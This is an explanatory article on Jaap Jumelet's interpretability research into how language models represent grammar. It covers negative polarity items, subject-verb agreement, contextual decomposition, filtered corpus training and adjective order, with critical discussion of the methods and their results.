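# Jaap Jumelet on probing the linguistic knowledge inside language models

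## Jumelet's research question and the methods for answering it

Jaap Jumelet is a computational linguist who studies what language models know about grammar. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict a word from its context. Nobody gives it grammatical rules or tells it which words are nouns, yet it produces mostly grammatical text. In the doctoral thesis *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), Jumelet asked whether such models have humanlike notions of grammatical structure, and how to find that structure inside them. Most of the work addresses the second question, because every current method of examining a network sometimes detects grammar that the network does not use.

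### Career and views on the field

Jumelet took a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence at Utrecht, where students learned formal theories of syntax and semantics long before they studied neural networks. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, was gaining ground at the time, and Jumelet recalls in the thesis preface being puzzled that the two lines of research stayed so far apart. Jumelet combined them during a master's degree in Amsterdam. In one of the courses, Dieuwke Hupkes, who used linguistic theory to interpret neural networks, discussed a 2016 paper by Tal Linzen and others on subject-verb agreement. Jumelet approached her about doing similar work, which led to a 2018 study of words such as "any" and "ever".

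Jumelet then did a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), where Willem Zuidema supervised him and Raquel Fernández co-supervised. During his doctorate he also released diagNNose, a software library for analysing neural networks. He defended his thesis on 10 December 2024 and then became a postdoctoral researcher with Arianna Bisazza at the University of Groningen. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026), the slides for a talk on testing grammar in 101 languages, lists two aims for that post: to use insights from language acquisition to build better models for languages with little text, and to find out which features of a language make it harder to learn.

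He has also helped to run two workshops. BlackboxNLP is a yearly meeting on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, and Jumelet is listed among its organisers in the 2023 proceedings (Belinkov, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and the 2024 call for papers (BlackboxNLP, 2024). BabyLM is a competition, now with its own workshop, to train models on an amount of text closer to what a child hears. He is a co-editor of its proceedings for 2025 and 2026, according to *Jaap Jumelet*, his author page in the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's papers.

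Jumelet makes few general remarks about AI, most of them in his thesis. In 2018 the models he worked with were over a thousand times smaller than ChatGPT, and interpretability was a niche. Within a few years interpretability had become one of the busiest topics in AI, which Jumelet calls "a blessing and a curse" for a doctoral student. In the preface he complains that the commercial interests of big technology companies seem to drive progress more than any effort to develop and deploy AI ethically and fairly, though he offers this as an impression and does not argue for it. He is also optimistic that AI research can help answer fundamental questions in linguistics and other sciences.

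The thesis's closing chapter expands on both remarks. On fairness, Jumelet notes that the field's focus on English has produced systems that may serve other languages badly. Lack of text explains much of that gap, but some languages also seem harder for current methods to model because of how they build words and sentences. On the scientific side, his best example is work by Yair Lakretz and others, who used the behaviour of language models on complicated agreement patterns to predict how people would process the same patterns, then confirmed the prediction in experiments with people. He cautions that models may show little about how people listen or read, because they learn only from what people produce.

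A search of the web, the news and Jumelet's social media posts found no public statement on AI risk, safety or governance. His most closely related research is probably *The Birth of Bias* (2022), in which Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues traced how a small model comes to represent gender during training and warned that careless attempts to remove bias could add new biases.

### What a language model computes

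Suppose a model has read the words "The keys next to the cabinet". It now gives every word in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of word $w$, then

$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to one. The denominator is the same for every word, which means that the model prefers "are" to "is" exactly when the logit of "are" is higher. During training, the model sees which word actually came next in a text, and an algorithm nudges the numbers inside the network so that this word would have been a little more probable.

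Perplexity measures how well the model has learned to do this. For a text of $N$ words it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among 50 words. One small model in the thesis, trained on 500,000 sentences of natural text, reached 115. Perplexity is an average over all the words in a text, though, and the number of a verb after a misleading noun comes up rarely. A model could fail at agreement in such sentences and hardly pay for it in perplexity, so studying grammar takes more pointed tests.

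Jumelet's studies use two network designs. The older is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarizes everything so far. In the example, the LSTM has to retain information about "keys" through four more words before the verb arrives. The newer design, the Transformer, is used in current language models. It also has hidden states, one for each word at each layer of the network. A mechanism called self-attention lets each position use information directly from other positions, so information about "keys" can reach the verb without passing through "next", "to" and "the". This helps with dependencies between distant words, and it also lets the computer process all the words of a training text at once. Jumelet remarks that word-by-word reading is arguably closer to what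 people do. Most of his thesis nonetheless concerns Transformers, with LSTMs in three of the chapters.

The models described so far are causal, which means they predict each word from only the words to its left. Masked models instead fill in a hidden word using the rest of the sentence. Jumelet uses both kinds, but mainly causal ones, partly because working from left to right resembles how people process language.

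Neither design contains a slot marked "subject" or "plural". Earlier language software did. Experts annotated sentences with parse trees, which are diagrams of how phrases nest inside each other, and the program worked on those trees, so anyone could look up which phrase it treated as the subject. In a neural network that information, if it is there at all, is spread across hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

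### Four questions about one sentence

Jumelet organizes the available methods using a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in 1976 for explaining any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system does and which problem it solves. The algorithmic level concerns how it does this and what representations it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical machinery that carries it out. The thesis examines subject-verb agreement at all three levels.

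A minimal pair consists of two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "The keys next to the cabinet are" and "The keys next to the cabinet is". The test is whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A model that simply matched the verb to the closest noun would get this wrong, because that noun is the singular "cabinet". The test needs only the model's output probabilities, so researchers can use it to compare an LSTM with a Transformer, or a tiny model with an enormous one.

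A single pair proves very little. A model that always gave "are" a higher probability than "is" would pass, and only a test that also included "The key next to the cabinets is" would catch it. A good score is evidence of grammatical knowledge only to the extent that the test rules out simpler explanations, which researchers have to think of first. Jumelet acknowledges that this is a matter of judgement and differs from one construction to the next. Even a very well-designed set of pairs doesn't show how the model arrives at its probabilities.

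One way to study how the model works is to test whether it has stored the fact that the subject is plural. A diagnostic classifier, or probe, is a small program trained to detect such a fact from the hidden states. The researcher runs many singular and plural nouns through the model, saves the hidden states and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. In the simplest case the probe is linear, which means it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and classifies the noun as plural if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights then show which parts of the hidden state carry the information. A probe can memorise that "keys" is plural without finding any general signal, so in a probing experiment on parts of speech, Jumelet tested the probe on words that were not in its training data.

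A probe may decode "plural" from the hidden state just before the verb even if the model predicts "are" on some other basis. Probing therefore shows that a concept can be decoded, but not that the model relies on it. Several groups have tried to test for this reliance by erasing the concept from the hidden states and checking whether the model's predictions change.

Feature attribution traces a prediction, such as "are", back to the input words that produced it. Many such methods divide the model's score into one contribution per word. In Jumelet's illustration, "keys" raises the score of the plural verb and "cabinet" lowers it. Most methods calculate these contributions through some form of removal, replacing a word with a neutral stand-in or a contrasting word and measuring how much the prediction changes.

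There is no obvious neutral stand-in for "keys", and different choices lead to different scores. Attribution methods disagree, often badly, and users can't tell from the scores alone which to believe. A second problem is that a sum of scores for individual words may not be the right kind of explanation. "Cabinet" should not control the verb because "next to" makes it part of a modifier, and that effect comes from the words jointly. Jumelet devoted a chapter of the thesis to interactions between words.

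The thesis places both probes and attributions at the algorithmic level. This is a bit imprecise, since an attribution method that only swaps words and measures the change in output needs no more access to the network than a minimal pair test does. But the ordering is a useful reminder that these methods answer different questions, and that a good result from one cannot replace a result from another.

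The lowest-level question is which components of the network produced its output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits, small sets of components that together produce one behaviour. For the cabinet sentence, Jumelet sketches what he labels a fictional circuit, which picks up the grammatical number of the subject and suppresses that of the nouns between the subject and the verb. Researchers had by then found circuits in real models for other tasks, such as deciding which of two numbers is greater, but finding one takes a great deal of computation.

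Jumelet's own experiments make almost no use of circuits, and he reconsiders this in the thesis's conclusion, writing that the focus on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal". The study began in 2021, when attribution dominated the field and mechanistic work had barely started. Some of his problems might be less severe with methods that stay close to the network's actual parts, but this is a guess, as he ran no comparison. It agrees with a tutorial from the same year as the thesis, *Transformer-specific Interpretability* (2024), in which Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues warned that methods designed to work on any network can give misleading results on Transformers.

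### Plausible and faithful explanations

This is the problem of faithfulness. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes. An attribution that credits "keys" with the plural verb will convince any linguist because it matches how English works, but that match is not evidence about the network. A method that always credited the grammatical subject would look just as convincing when applied to a model that was guessing.

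Checking whether an explanation is faithful to a model's workings is circular, because one would have to know those workings already, and then the explanation would be unnecessary. Jumelet describes two ways that people have tried to avoid this problem. One, borrowed from the study of causality, is to intervene on the supposed cause and see whether the effect follows. The other is to train a model in a setting so controlled that there is little doubt about what it must have learned. Jumelet uses the second in the last part of the thesis. In one chapter, the models learn small artificial languages with known rules. A model that masters such a language perfectly presumably follows the rules, so a faithful method should recover them. In the next chapter, he and Zuidema work on a larger scale, deriving a huge probabilistic grammar from a large body of natural text and training models on sentences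 generated from that grammar.

When Jumelet wrote the thesis, probes and minimal pairs both suggested that language models learn grammatical structure and do more than memorise fragments of text. He calls this evidence converging but not conclusive, since each method has produced false positives. Other results pointed the other way. Some models seemed oddly insensitive to word order (though other researchers contested this), some relied on shallow shortcuts, and some handled negation poorly. Artificial languages give firmer evidence, but Jumelet acknowledges that a method that gives faithful explanations for a toy language may not do so for English, a question he leaves open.

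## Negative polarity items: what a diagnostic classifier finds and whether the model uses it

Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words such as "any", "ever" and "anymore" that are acceptable only in certain contexts, the most familiar of which is negation. For example, "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is good English, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. Linguists say that a word like "didn't" licenses the NPI, and call that word the licensor.

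Not every licensor looks negative. An influential proposal from the 1970s is that NPIs need downward monotone contexts, which allow inference from a general term to a more specific one. For example, "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Without the negation, the context is upward monotone, because the inference goes from specific to general: "Mary ate chocolate cookies" implies "Mary ate cookies". The proposal correctly covers "every". "Every student left" implies "Every tall student left", and "Every student with any sense left" is acceptable, while "Some student with any sense left" is not.

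The rule has exceptions ("most" licenses NPIs without being downward monotone), and linguists have no complete theory. But it does seem to describe something psychological, because how plausible people find the inference in a context predicts how acceptable they find an NPI there. Jumelet wanted to know whether the same link exists in a language model. This is hard to test because a model could get most NPIs right just by learning that "any" often follows "not".

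### The 2018 study

In *Do Language Models Understand Anything?*, Jumelet and Hupkes (2018) began with the simplest cases. They searched 11.2 million sentences from Google Books for "any" and its relatives ("anyone", "anywhere" and so on) licensed by "not", "n't", "never" or "nobody". They ran the resulting 112,299 sentences through an LSTM that another group had trained.

Their first test removed the licensor, turning "Bill did not buy any books" into "Bill did buy any books". The model strongly preferred the original, but this is weak evidence, because rewriting a natural sentence tends to make it worse anyway. Even with the NPI left out of the comparison, the original had the lower perplexity in 92.7% of cases. So they added a control, replacing "any" with "some", which fits better in positive sentences. The model strongly preferred "any" in the original sentences, but in the rewritten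 ones "any" was more probable than "some" only 19.1% of the time. Both words follow the same text in each comparison, so the awkwardness of the rewriting can't explain the switch.

They then tested for scope, the stretch of the sentence in which the licensor can license an NPI. In "The man that died didn't have any relatives, but he died peacefully", the scope of "n't" ends at the comma. A diagnostic classifier used the model's hidden state at each word to label that word as the licensor, the NPI, or a word before, inside or after the scope. It labelled 89.7% of words correctly, compared with 72.5% for a classifier that used ready-made word vectors and no language model. The LSTM-based classifier correctly labelled 90.3% of the first words after the scope, but it often mislabelled later words in long sentences.

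The model's preferences weakened as the distance between licensor and NPI grew. In 47.2% of the sentences the two were two positions apart, so the model may have had less training on longer distances. Every licensor was a negative word, usually close to "any", so the study couldn't distinguish knowledge of a kind of context from familiarity with a common word pattern.

### Five experiments on monotonicity

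Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, studied that problem in a much wider range of contexts. They trained their own LSTMs on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, so they could also change the training text. They tested the models on an existing collection of 106,000 downward monotone sentences in nine types of context, with minimally different upward monotone versions. For instance, "Only the boys had ever" has the counterpart "Even the boys had ever".

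Experiment 1 tested whether the hidden states distinguish the two kinds of context. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the hidden state just before the NPI, using Jumelet's diagNNose software. When the training and test sentences both came from all nine types, the classifier was right 97% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It could have learned a separate cue for each type, so they also trained classifiers on eight types and tested them on the ninth. Accuracy then ranged from 97% for phrases like "no teacher" to 66% for superlatives. It stayed above 90% for five types, which suggests that the model's representation of monotonicity is partly shared across types.

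Experiment 2 tested the model's own predictions by checking whether "ever" is more probable after "Did the boy" than after "The boy did". The model gave the NPI a higher probability in the right context between 72% and 93% of the time, depending on the type. Earlier studies had found that LSTMs performed below chance on NPIs. The difference may be partly due to scoring, because those studies compared the probabilities of whole sentences, where words unrelated to the NPI can outweigh the effect of the NPI itself.

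Experiment 3 tried to connect the two results. The last step in the network is simple enough to write down. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, the logit of word $w$ is

$$z_w = \mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_w$$

where $\mathbf{u}_w$ is a list of output weights for that word and $b_w$ is a constant. The classifier has the same form. It computes $\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{h} + c$ and decides "downward" if the result is high enough. Since $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{u}_w$ have the same length, one can compare them directly, and Jumelet and his co-authors did so with cosine similarity:

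$$\cos(\mathbf{d}, \mathbf{u}_w) = \frac{\mathbf{d} \cdot \mathbf{u}_w}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert \, \lVert\mathbf{u}_w\rVert}$$

They calculated this for all 50,000 words in the vocabulary, sorted the words from most to least similar, and checked where 11 NPIs ranked. For the classifier trained on all nine types, the median rank was 9. The best possible median for 11 words is 6, and chance would give about 25,000.

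The classifier learned from positions just before an NPI, so it may have found a signal for "an NPI may come next" rather than monotonicity. Its resemblance to the NPI weights would then be unsurprising. Experiment 4 tested this by training new models on text without any sentences containing any of 40 NPI expressions. A classifier on their hidden states still reached 95% accuracy. Accuracy on most held-out types changed little, although for superlatives it fell from 66% to 57%, which is not far above guessing.

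Experiment 5 dealt with word patterns. For each type of context, the researchers removed from the training data only the sentences in which that type licensed an NPI. For adverbs, they deleted sentences like "Mary rarely ate any cookies" but kept "Mary rarely ate cookies". The new models could still learn about "rarely" and "any", but had no examples of "rarely" licensing "any". The table gives the results for each type. The ranks in the last column come from classifiers that were each trained on a single type of context, unlike the classifier that gave a median of 9.

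| Context type | Example | Classifier accuracy, type held out | NPI preference, full → filtered text | Median NPI rank, full → filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner negation | "No teacher says…" | 97% | 93% → 89% | 16 → 622 |
| "Only" | "Only the boys had ever…" | 94% | 84% → 74% | 449 → 1,418 |
| Adverbs | "A lady rarely ever…" | 93% | 88% → 81% | 14 → 35 |
| Embedded questions | "…wonder whether the lady admires any…" | 93% | 85% → 83% | 82 → 297 |
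| Sentential negation | "The dancer was not saying…" | 91% | 82% → 69% | 28 → 1,152 |
| Conditionals | "If the dancers see any…" | 81% | 80% → 65% | 1,121 → 6,634 |
| Simple questions | "Did the boy ever listen?" | 80% | 72% → 68% | 14,124 → 28,670 |
| Quantifiers | "Every senator who had ever…" | 78% | 79% → 69% | 206 → 1,509 |
| Superlatives | "…the oldest dish that the adult had ever…" | 66% | 76% → 72% | 1,248 → 3,288 |

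The preference for NPIs in the right context fell in every case but stayed well above 50%. The ranks worsened more. Jumelet and colleagues call this a slight drop, which seems to understate the change for sentential negation, where the median rank went from 28 to 1,152, though that is still in the top 3% of the vocabulary. Simple questions already ranked poorly with the full text, and after filtering their rank was no better than chance, probably because questions have an overall structure rather than a single licensing word.

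### Does the model use what the classifier finds?

Decoding monotonicity from the hidden states doesn't show that the model relies on it, and the classifier may not have found monotonicity at all. After "A lady rarely", the hidden state presumably still encodes the word "rarely". A classifier could learn that "rarely" goes with one label and "sometimes" with the other, and score well regardless of how the model handles "ever".

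Part of this worry is that the classifier has done the learning itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to test for this. The researcher assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of classifier to predict those labels from the same hidden states. Because the labels are random, the classifier can score well only by memorising which label goes with each word. If it does almost as well on this task as on the real one, its success on the real one is weak evidence about the model.

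Jumelet and colleagues ran no control tasks and left such refinements to future work. Their held-out contexts provide a similar check, because memorising "rarely" and "not" helps little with "only". The held-out scores are therefore more informative than the 97%, and they are good evidence for negation and adverbs but poor evidence for superlatives.

Control tasks can't show that a model uses the property, however. Experiment 3 comes closest to showing this, because of how the last step computes the logits. If we move the hidden state slightly along the classifier's direction, from $\mathbf{h}$ to $\mathbf{h} + \epsilon\mathbf{d}$, the logit of word $w$ changes by $\epsilon\,\mathbf{u}_w \cdot \mathbf{d}$. This change is positive for words whose output weights point in a similar direction to $\mathbf{d}$. So the part of the hidden state that the classifier uses to detect "downward monotone"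 also raises the scores of most of these NPIs.

Experiments 4 and 5 make the less interesting explanations harder to believe. An LSTM can develop a monotonicity signal without training on NPIs, and the preference for NPIs persists in contexts where they never appeared in training. But experiment 4 uses different models from experiment 3, so it only suggests that the classifier found this signal in the original models. The ranking shows that NPI weights resemble the classifier more than other words' weights do, but not how much of the model's preference for "any" depends on that resemblance. Erasing the classifier's direction from the hidden states would be a more direct test. Without that test, the claim of "use" in the paper's title is a reasonable inference for negation and adverbs, a weaker one for conditionals and superlatives, and unsupported for simple questions.

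Jumelet and his co-authors also ask whether the model has learned the inferences themselves or relies on "some other property" that these contexts share. None of the five experiments tests whether a model treats "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies" as following from "Mary didn't eat cookies". A model that never saw "not" license "any" still saw "never" license it, and the two words have much in common besides monotonicity. The researchers suggest testing models on the inferences and checking whether the results match the categories the classifier finds. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025), which also used filtered training text, gives some reason for caution. It found that small models generalised to the form of "let alone" but not to its meaning.

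### Removing constructions from the training text

Experiment 5 became the basis for a larger project, in which Jumelet, Abhinav Patil, Shane Steinert-Threlkeld and others developed filtered corpus training. They remove a construction from the training text, train a new model and test it on that construction. If the model still distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, it must have learned from indirect evidence, meaning related constructions that remained in the text.

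One of their filters removed every sentence whose subject contained a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The training text still included verbs agreeing with simpler subjects, and such phrases in objects, so the model had to combine the two to get the test sentences right. Other filters removed certain nouns or verbs from a construction but left the construction itself in place. The team trained five LSTMs and five Transformers on each of 15 filtered versions of an English Wikipedia corpus and on the full version, making 160 models with about 67 to 68 million parameters each. They tested the models on BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs.

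Jumelet reports in the thesis that filtering lowered accuracy on the targeted constructions by an average of 5.41 percentage points for LSTMs and 4.62 for Transformers. The Transformers were clearly better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 47.13 against 53.56 for the LSTMs, but they did not generalise statistically significantly better.

Some losses were much larger than the average. When the filter removed sentences with prepositional phrases in their subjects, LSTMs lost 23.2 points on such sentences and Transformers lost 7.9. When it removed NPIs after "only", Transformers lost 29.3 points and LSTMs lost 6.9. The models also weren't especially good to begin with. After filtering, Transformers averaged 68.8% on the targeted constructions and LSTMs 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%. A loss of about five points is therefore roughly a fifth to a quarter of their original advantage over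 guessing. The models kept most of that advantage, which is the important result, but the thesis understates the loss when it calls the impact "quite low".

Scores for individual sentences help explain the pattern. Filtering usually shrank the gap in probability between the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentence, but where the gap had been wide, the grammatical sentence remained more probable.

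Later work points in a similar direction. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found no consistent effect of removing direct evidence for either LSTMs or Transformers, and removal sometimes helped. It is less clear which indirect evidence the models rely on. In Jumelet's study, they handled even some constructions with no obvious source of indirect evidence, such as the rule against "No actor arrived at at most six lakes". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) addresses this question with influence functions, which estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a prediction.

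### Adjective order and the pull of frequency

Another chapter of the thesis gives a less flattering picture. English speakers say "large wooden box" and seldom "wooden large box", though this is a preference that context can reverse. Jumelet and his co-authors collected 2,678 sentences with two adjectives before a noun, swapped the adjectives, and checked which order was more probable under a model. They used the Pythia models, a family of Transformers whose training text is public, so they could count how often each pair of adjectives had occurred in each order.

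The largest model preferred the original adjective order in 94.1% of cases. Explanations from linguistics predicted that order much less accurately. Putting the more subjective adjective first was right 69.3% of the time, and putting the shorter one first was no better than chance. But choosing whichever order was more frequent in the training text was right 90.3% of the time, so a model could achieve most of its accuracy by remembering adjective pairs.

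Only 4 of the 2,678 pairs were missing from the whole training text, far too few to test whether the models do anything more. The researchers instead tested copies of the models saved early in training, using pairs that had not yet appeared in either order in the text those copies were trained on. Accuracy on these pairs reached about 85%. It fell later in training as fewer unseen pairs remained, probably because the remaining ones were harder. Context mattered too. The real beginning of the sentence strengthened the preference for the original order in 65.1% of cases, compared with 39.6% for a random beginning.

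A later version of the study used 9,396 sentences, and both numbers fell, to 91.7% for the largest model and 86.8% for the pair counts. *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024) says in its abstract that models "generalize robustly" to unseen combinations, but its discussion calls the generalisation "limited". The 85% supports the first description better, at least for pairs that are new to the model early in training. "Limited" fits the fully trained model, whose preferences follow the counts closely. The researchers add that people also reuse familiar word combinations, and that nobody has measured how much people's adjective order depends on memory.

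In the conclusion to his thesis, Jumelet acknowledges that these findings support opposing conclusions and offers two possible explanations without choosing between them. A thorough enough analysis of the training text might show that the apparent generalisation in the NPI and filtering studies is memorised patterns. Or adjective order might be unusual, because it depends on pairs of neighbouring words and a model has little need to form an abstract rule for it. To decide between these explanations, he suggests training models on artificial text whose statistics the researcher controls completely.

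A direct comparison of the studies is also risky because the filtering experiments removed the evidence and examined what remained, while the adjective study mostly examined models that had seen the evidence many times. A model that has seen "large wooden" thousands of times can prefer that order without a rule, so a close match with the counts doesn't show that the model lacks one. In the thesis, Jumelet proposes testing this by removing every sentence with two adjectives before a noun and training again.

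Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) did something close to this in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*. They broke up every phrase that combined words such as "these", "two" and "fluffy" before a noun, so that their models saw "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never "two fluffy dogs". Models of three sizes still preferred the usual English order in 70% to 76% of 150 test items. How strongly each kind of word occurs with particular nouns did not explain the preference. The test items didn't include pairs of adjectives, which may well be harder, since "wooden large box" is only a little odd while "fluffy two dogs" is plainly wrong.

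## Feature attribution: subject-verb agreement, the diagNNose library and artificial grammars

A model that gives "greet" a higher probability than "greets" after "The boys near the car" may have used the plural subject "boys", or it may just give plural verbs a higher probability by default. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) tried to distinguish these explanations using a method they called Generalised Contextual Decomposition, which traces predictions back to particular words.

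### Splitting a prediction into contributions

The method extends one that James Murdoch and others published in 2018. An LSTM reads the sentence as usual, but the researcher splits every hidden state into two parts:

$$\mathbf{h} = \boldsymbol{\beta} + \boldsymbol{\gamma}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the part that comes from a chosen phrase, such as "boys", and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ is the part that comes from everywhere else. With $\mathbf{u}_w$ again standing for a word's output weights, the logit splits in the same way:

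$$z_w = \mathbf{u}_w \cdot \boldsymbol{\beta} + \mathbf{u}_w \cdot \boldsymbol{\gamma} + b_w$$

The first term is the phrase's contribution, and dividing it by $z_w$ gives the phrase's share of the logit. If "greet" had a logit of 10 and "boys" contributed 6, the share would be 60%.

The hard part is keeping $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ and $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ separate while the LSTM reads the sentence. The word "boys" enters through $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and "near", "the" and "car" enter through $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$. At every word the LSTM also computes gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of its memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. The gate for keeping old memory is

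$$\mathbf{f}_t = \sigma(W\mathbf{x}_t + V\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ represents the current word, $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state and $\mathbf{b}$ is an intercept, a constant that the network adds whatever the input is. The function $\sigma$ squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Squashing a sum is not the same as squashing each term and adding the results, so it isn't obvious how much of the gate's value belongs to each term.

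One answer is to use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its players. The method adds the terms one at a time, records how much each one changes the result, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose an intercept and a phrase each supply the number 1, and the network applies tanh, another squashing function. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76 and tanh(2) is about 0.96, the first term added contributes 0.76 and the second only 0.20. Each term's average over the two orders is 0.48, and the two averages add up to the full 0.96.

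The LSTM then multiplies its gates by the contents of its memory. Each of these is now a sum of parts, so multiplying them out gives 15 products at every step. Some clearly belong to the phrase, but others mix the phrase with the rest of the sentence, and the researcher has to decide which count as "inside". Murdoch and his co-authors counted only products of the phrase with itself or with an intercept. Jumelet and colleagues added the products in which other words control a gate that lets information from the phrase through. They reasoned that "boys" determines the form of the verb, but the words in between determine when a verb is due.

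This choice makes the method "generalised". With a different set of products, the researchers could isolate the contribution of the intercepts, or that of the subject without the intercepts.

### Singular as the default

They applied the method to a two-layer LSTM that another group had trained on Wikipedia text, and got similar results from a second model. Each test sentence had a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. The table shows how often the correct verb scored higher, both in the full model and when the researchers counted only part of the logit.

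| Subject and distractor | Full model | Subject alone | Intercepts alone | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, singular ("The boys near the car greet") | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |
| Singular, plural ("The boy near the cars greets") | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |

When everything except the subject is ignored, accuracy rises to 100% for sentences with a plural subject, because the distraction is gone. With two singular nouns, accuracy falls from 99.2% to 93.0%, so the full model must get some of its preference for the singular verb from something other than the subject. One source is the intercepts, which score 98.8% here but 0% in the first row because they favour singular verbs almost regardless of the subject. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model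 predicts a singular verb by default, and a plural verb only when a plural noun provides enough evidence for it.

The singular noun does contribute something, though, so the difference between singular and plural is one of degree. The scores in the last column still include the output constant $b_w$, which on average favours plural verbs. When this constant is excluded along with the other intercepts, a singular subject with a plural distractor favours the correct verb 83.5% of the time.

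The default is singular, even though the plural verbs in the test occurred over five times as often in the training text as the singular ones. This may be less strange than it looks, because an English plural verb usually has the same form as the infinitive, as in "to greet". A simple count of word forms would therefore overstate how often the model saw plural agreement.

The result was similar for the pronouns "he" and "she". The intercepts alone favoured "he" in every test sentence, and the full model preferred "he" in 84.6% of sentences about two people in stereotypically female jobs. The default pronoun was also the more frequent one, as "he" occurred nearly four times as often as "she" in the training text.

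All these numbers depend on which products count as "inside" and on where the intercept comes in the order used to compute Shapley values. Murdoch and his co-authors had always put the intercept first. In the tanh example, that would give the intercept 0.76 and the phrase 0.20, instead of 0.48 each. Jumelet and colleagues discovered how much the order mattered only after peer review. They switched to averaging over all orders and published both sets of results.

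The general pattern held, but some numbers changed a great deal. For singular subjects with a plural distractor, accuracy without the intercepts rose from 14.3% to 60.5%. The singular noun seems to contribute almost nothing if the first figure is right, but a fair amount if the second is. So the evidence for a singular default is good, but the method doesn't reliably estimate how strong that default is.

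### The diagNNose library

Jumelet built this method into a software library, *diagNNose*, and presented it as a way to run several kinds of analysis on the same model (Jumelet, 2020). Its core function is to extract activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. These include hidden states at every layer and, for LSTMs, the values of the gates. The library saves them to disk, so a researcher can run the model once and then analyse particular words or sentences as often as needed.

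Three modules do the analysis. The "syntax" module runs minimal pair tests, including tests of agreement and negative polarity items. The "probe" module trains diagnostic classifiers alongside control tasks. The "attribute" module divides a prediction into contributions from the input words, using contextual decomposition or other approximations of Shapley values. Earlier code for contextual decomposition worked for only one network design, but this module handles both LSTMs and Transformers.

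To demonstrate the library, Jumelet tested the LSTM from the 2019 study and three Transformers on seven kinds of agreement sentence. All four models were almost perfect when only adverbs separated the subject from the verb. Sentences with a plural subject and a singular name, like "The women near John remember", were much harder. BERT chose the right verb 88.4% of the time, the LSTM 68.9% and RoBERTa 65.9%. DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa, scored 32.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Ordinary singular nouns lowered accuracy far less than names did, and DistilRoBERTa scored 85.3% on those sentences.

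Jumelet then used the attribution module on one of DistilRoBERTa's mistakes, "The athletes above Barbara approves". The subject "athletes" supported the plural verb, but not strongly enough to outweigh negative contributions from the rest of the input. This describes the mistake without really explaining it, and covers only one sentence. Jumelet argues that the contributions offer some assurance of faithfulness because they add up exactly to the logit. This assurance is weak, because many different divisions add up to the same total. In the tanh example, 0.48 and 0.48 add up to 0.96, and so do 0.76 and 0.20.

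The library no longer appears to be maintained. Its developers' shared account, i-machine-think (2021), released version 1.1 in March 2021, and the Python package index still offered that version in October 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / i-machine-think / diagNNose issue stats* showed no bug reports or proposed code changes in the year before February 2025. Newer tools for examining activations include the J-lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* and have released the code and an online demonstration.

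### Testing attribution methods on languages with known rules

To find out which methods to trust, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, turned to artificial languages. They studied interactions, the effects that two symbols have jointly. If $v$ is the model's output when only certain symbols are present, and a neutral stand-in replaces each of the others, the simplest measure of the interaction between symbols $i$ and $j$ is

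$$v(i \text{ and } j) - v(i \text{ only}) - v(j \text{ only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

This quantity is zero if the two effects are additive. Two of the methods they tested, the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, average it over different selections of the remaining symbols. Group ablation is cruder and measures how much the output changes when both symbols are replaced at once. Archipelago instead keeps a group of symbols and replaces everything else. Hessian methods use second derivatives to estimate how much the effect of one symbol depends on another.

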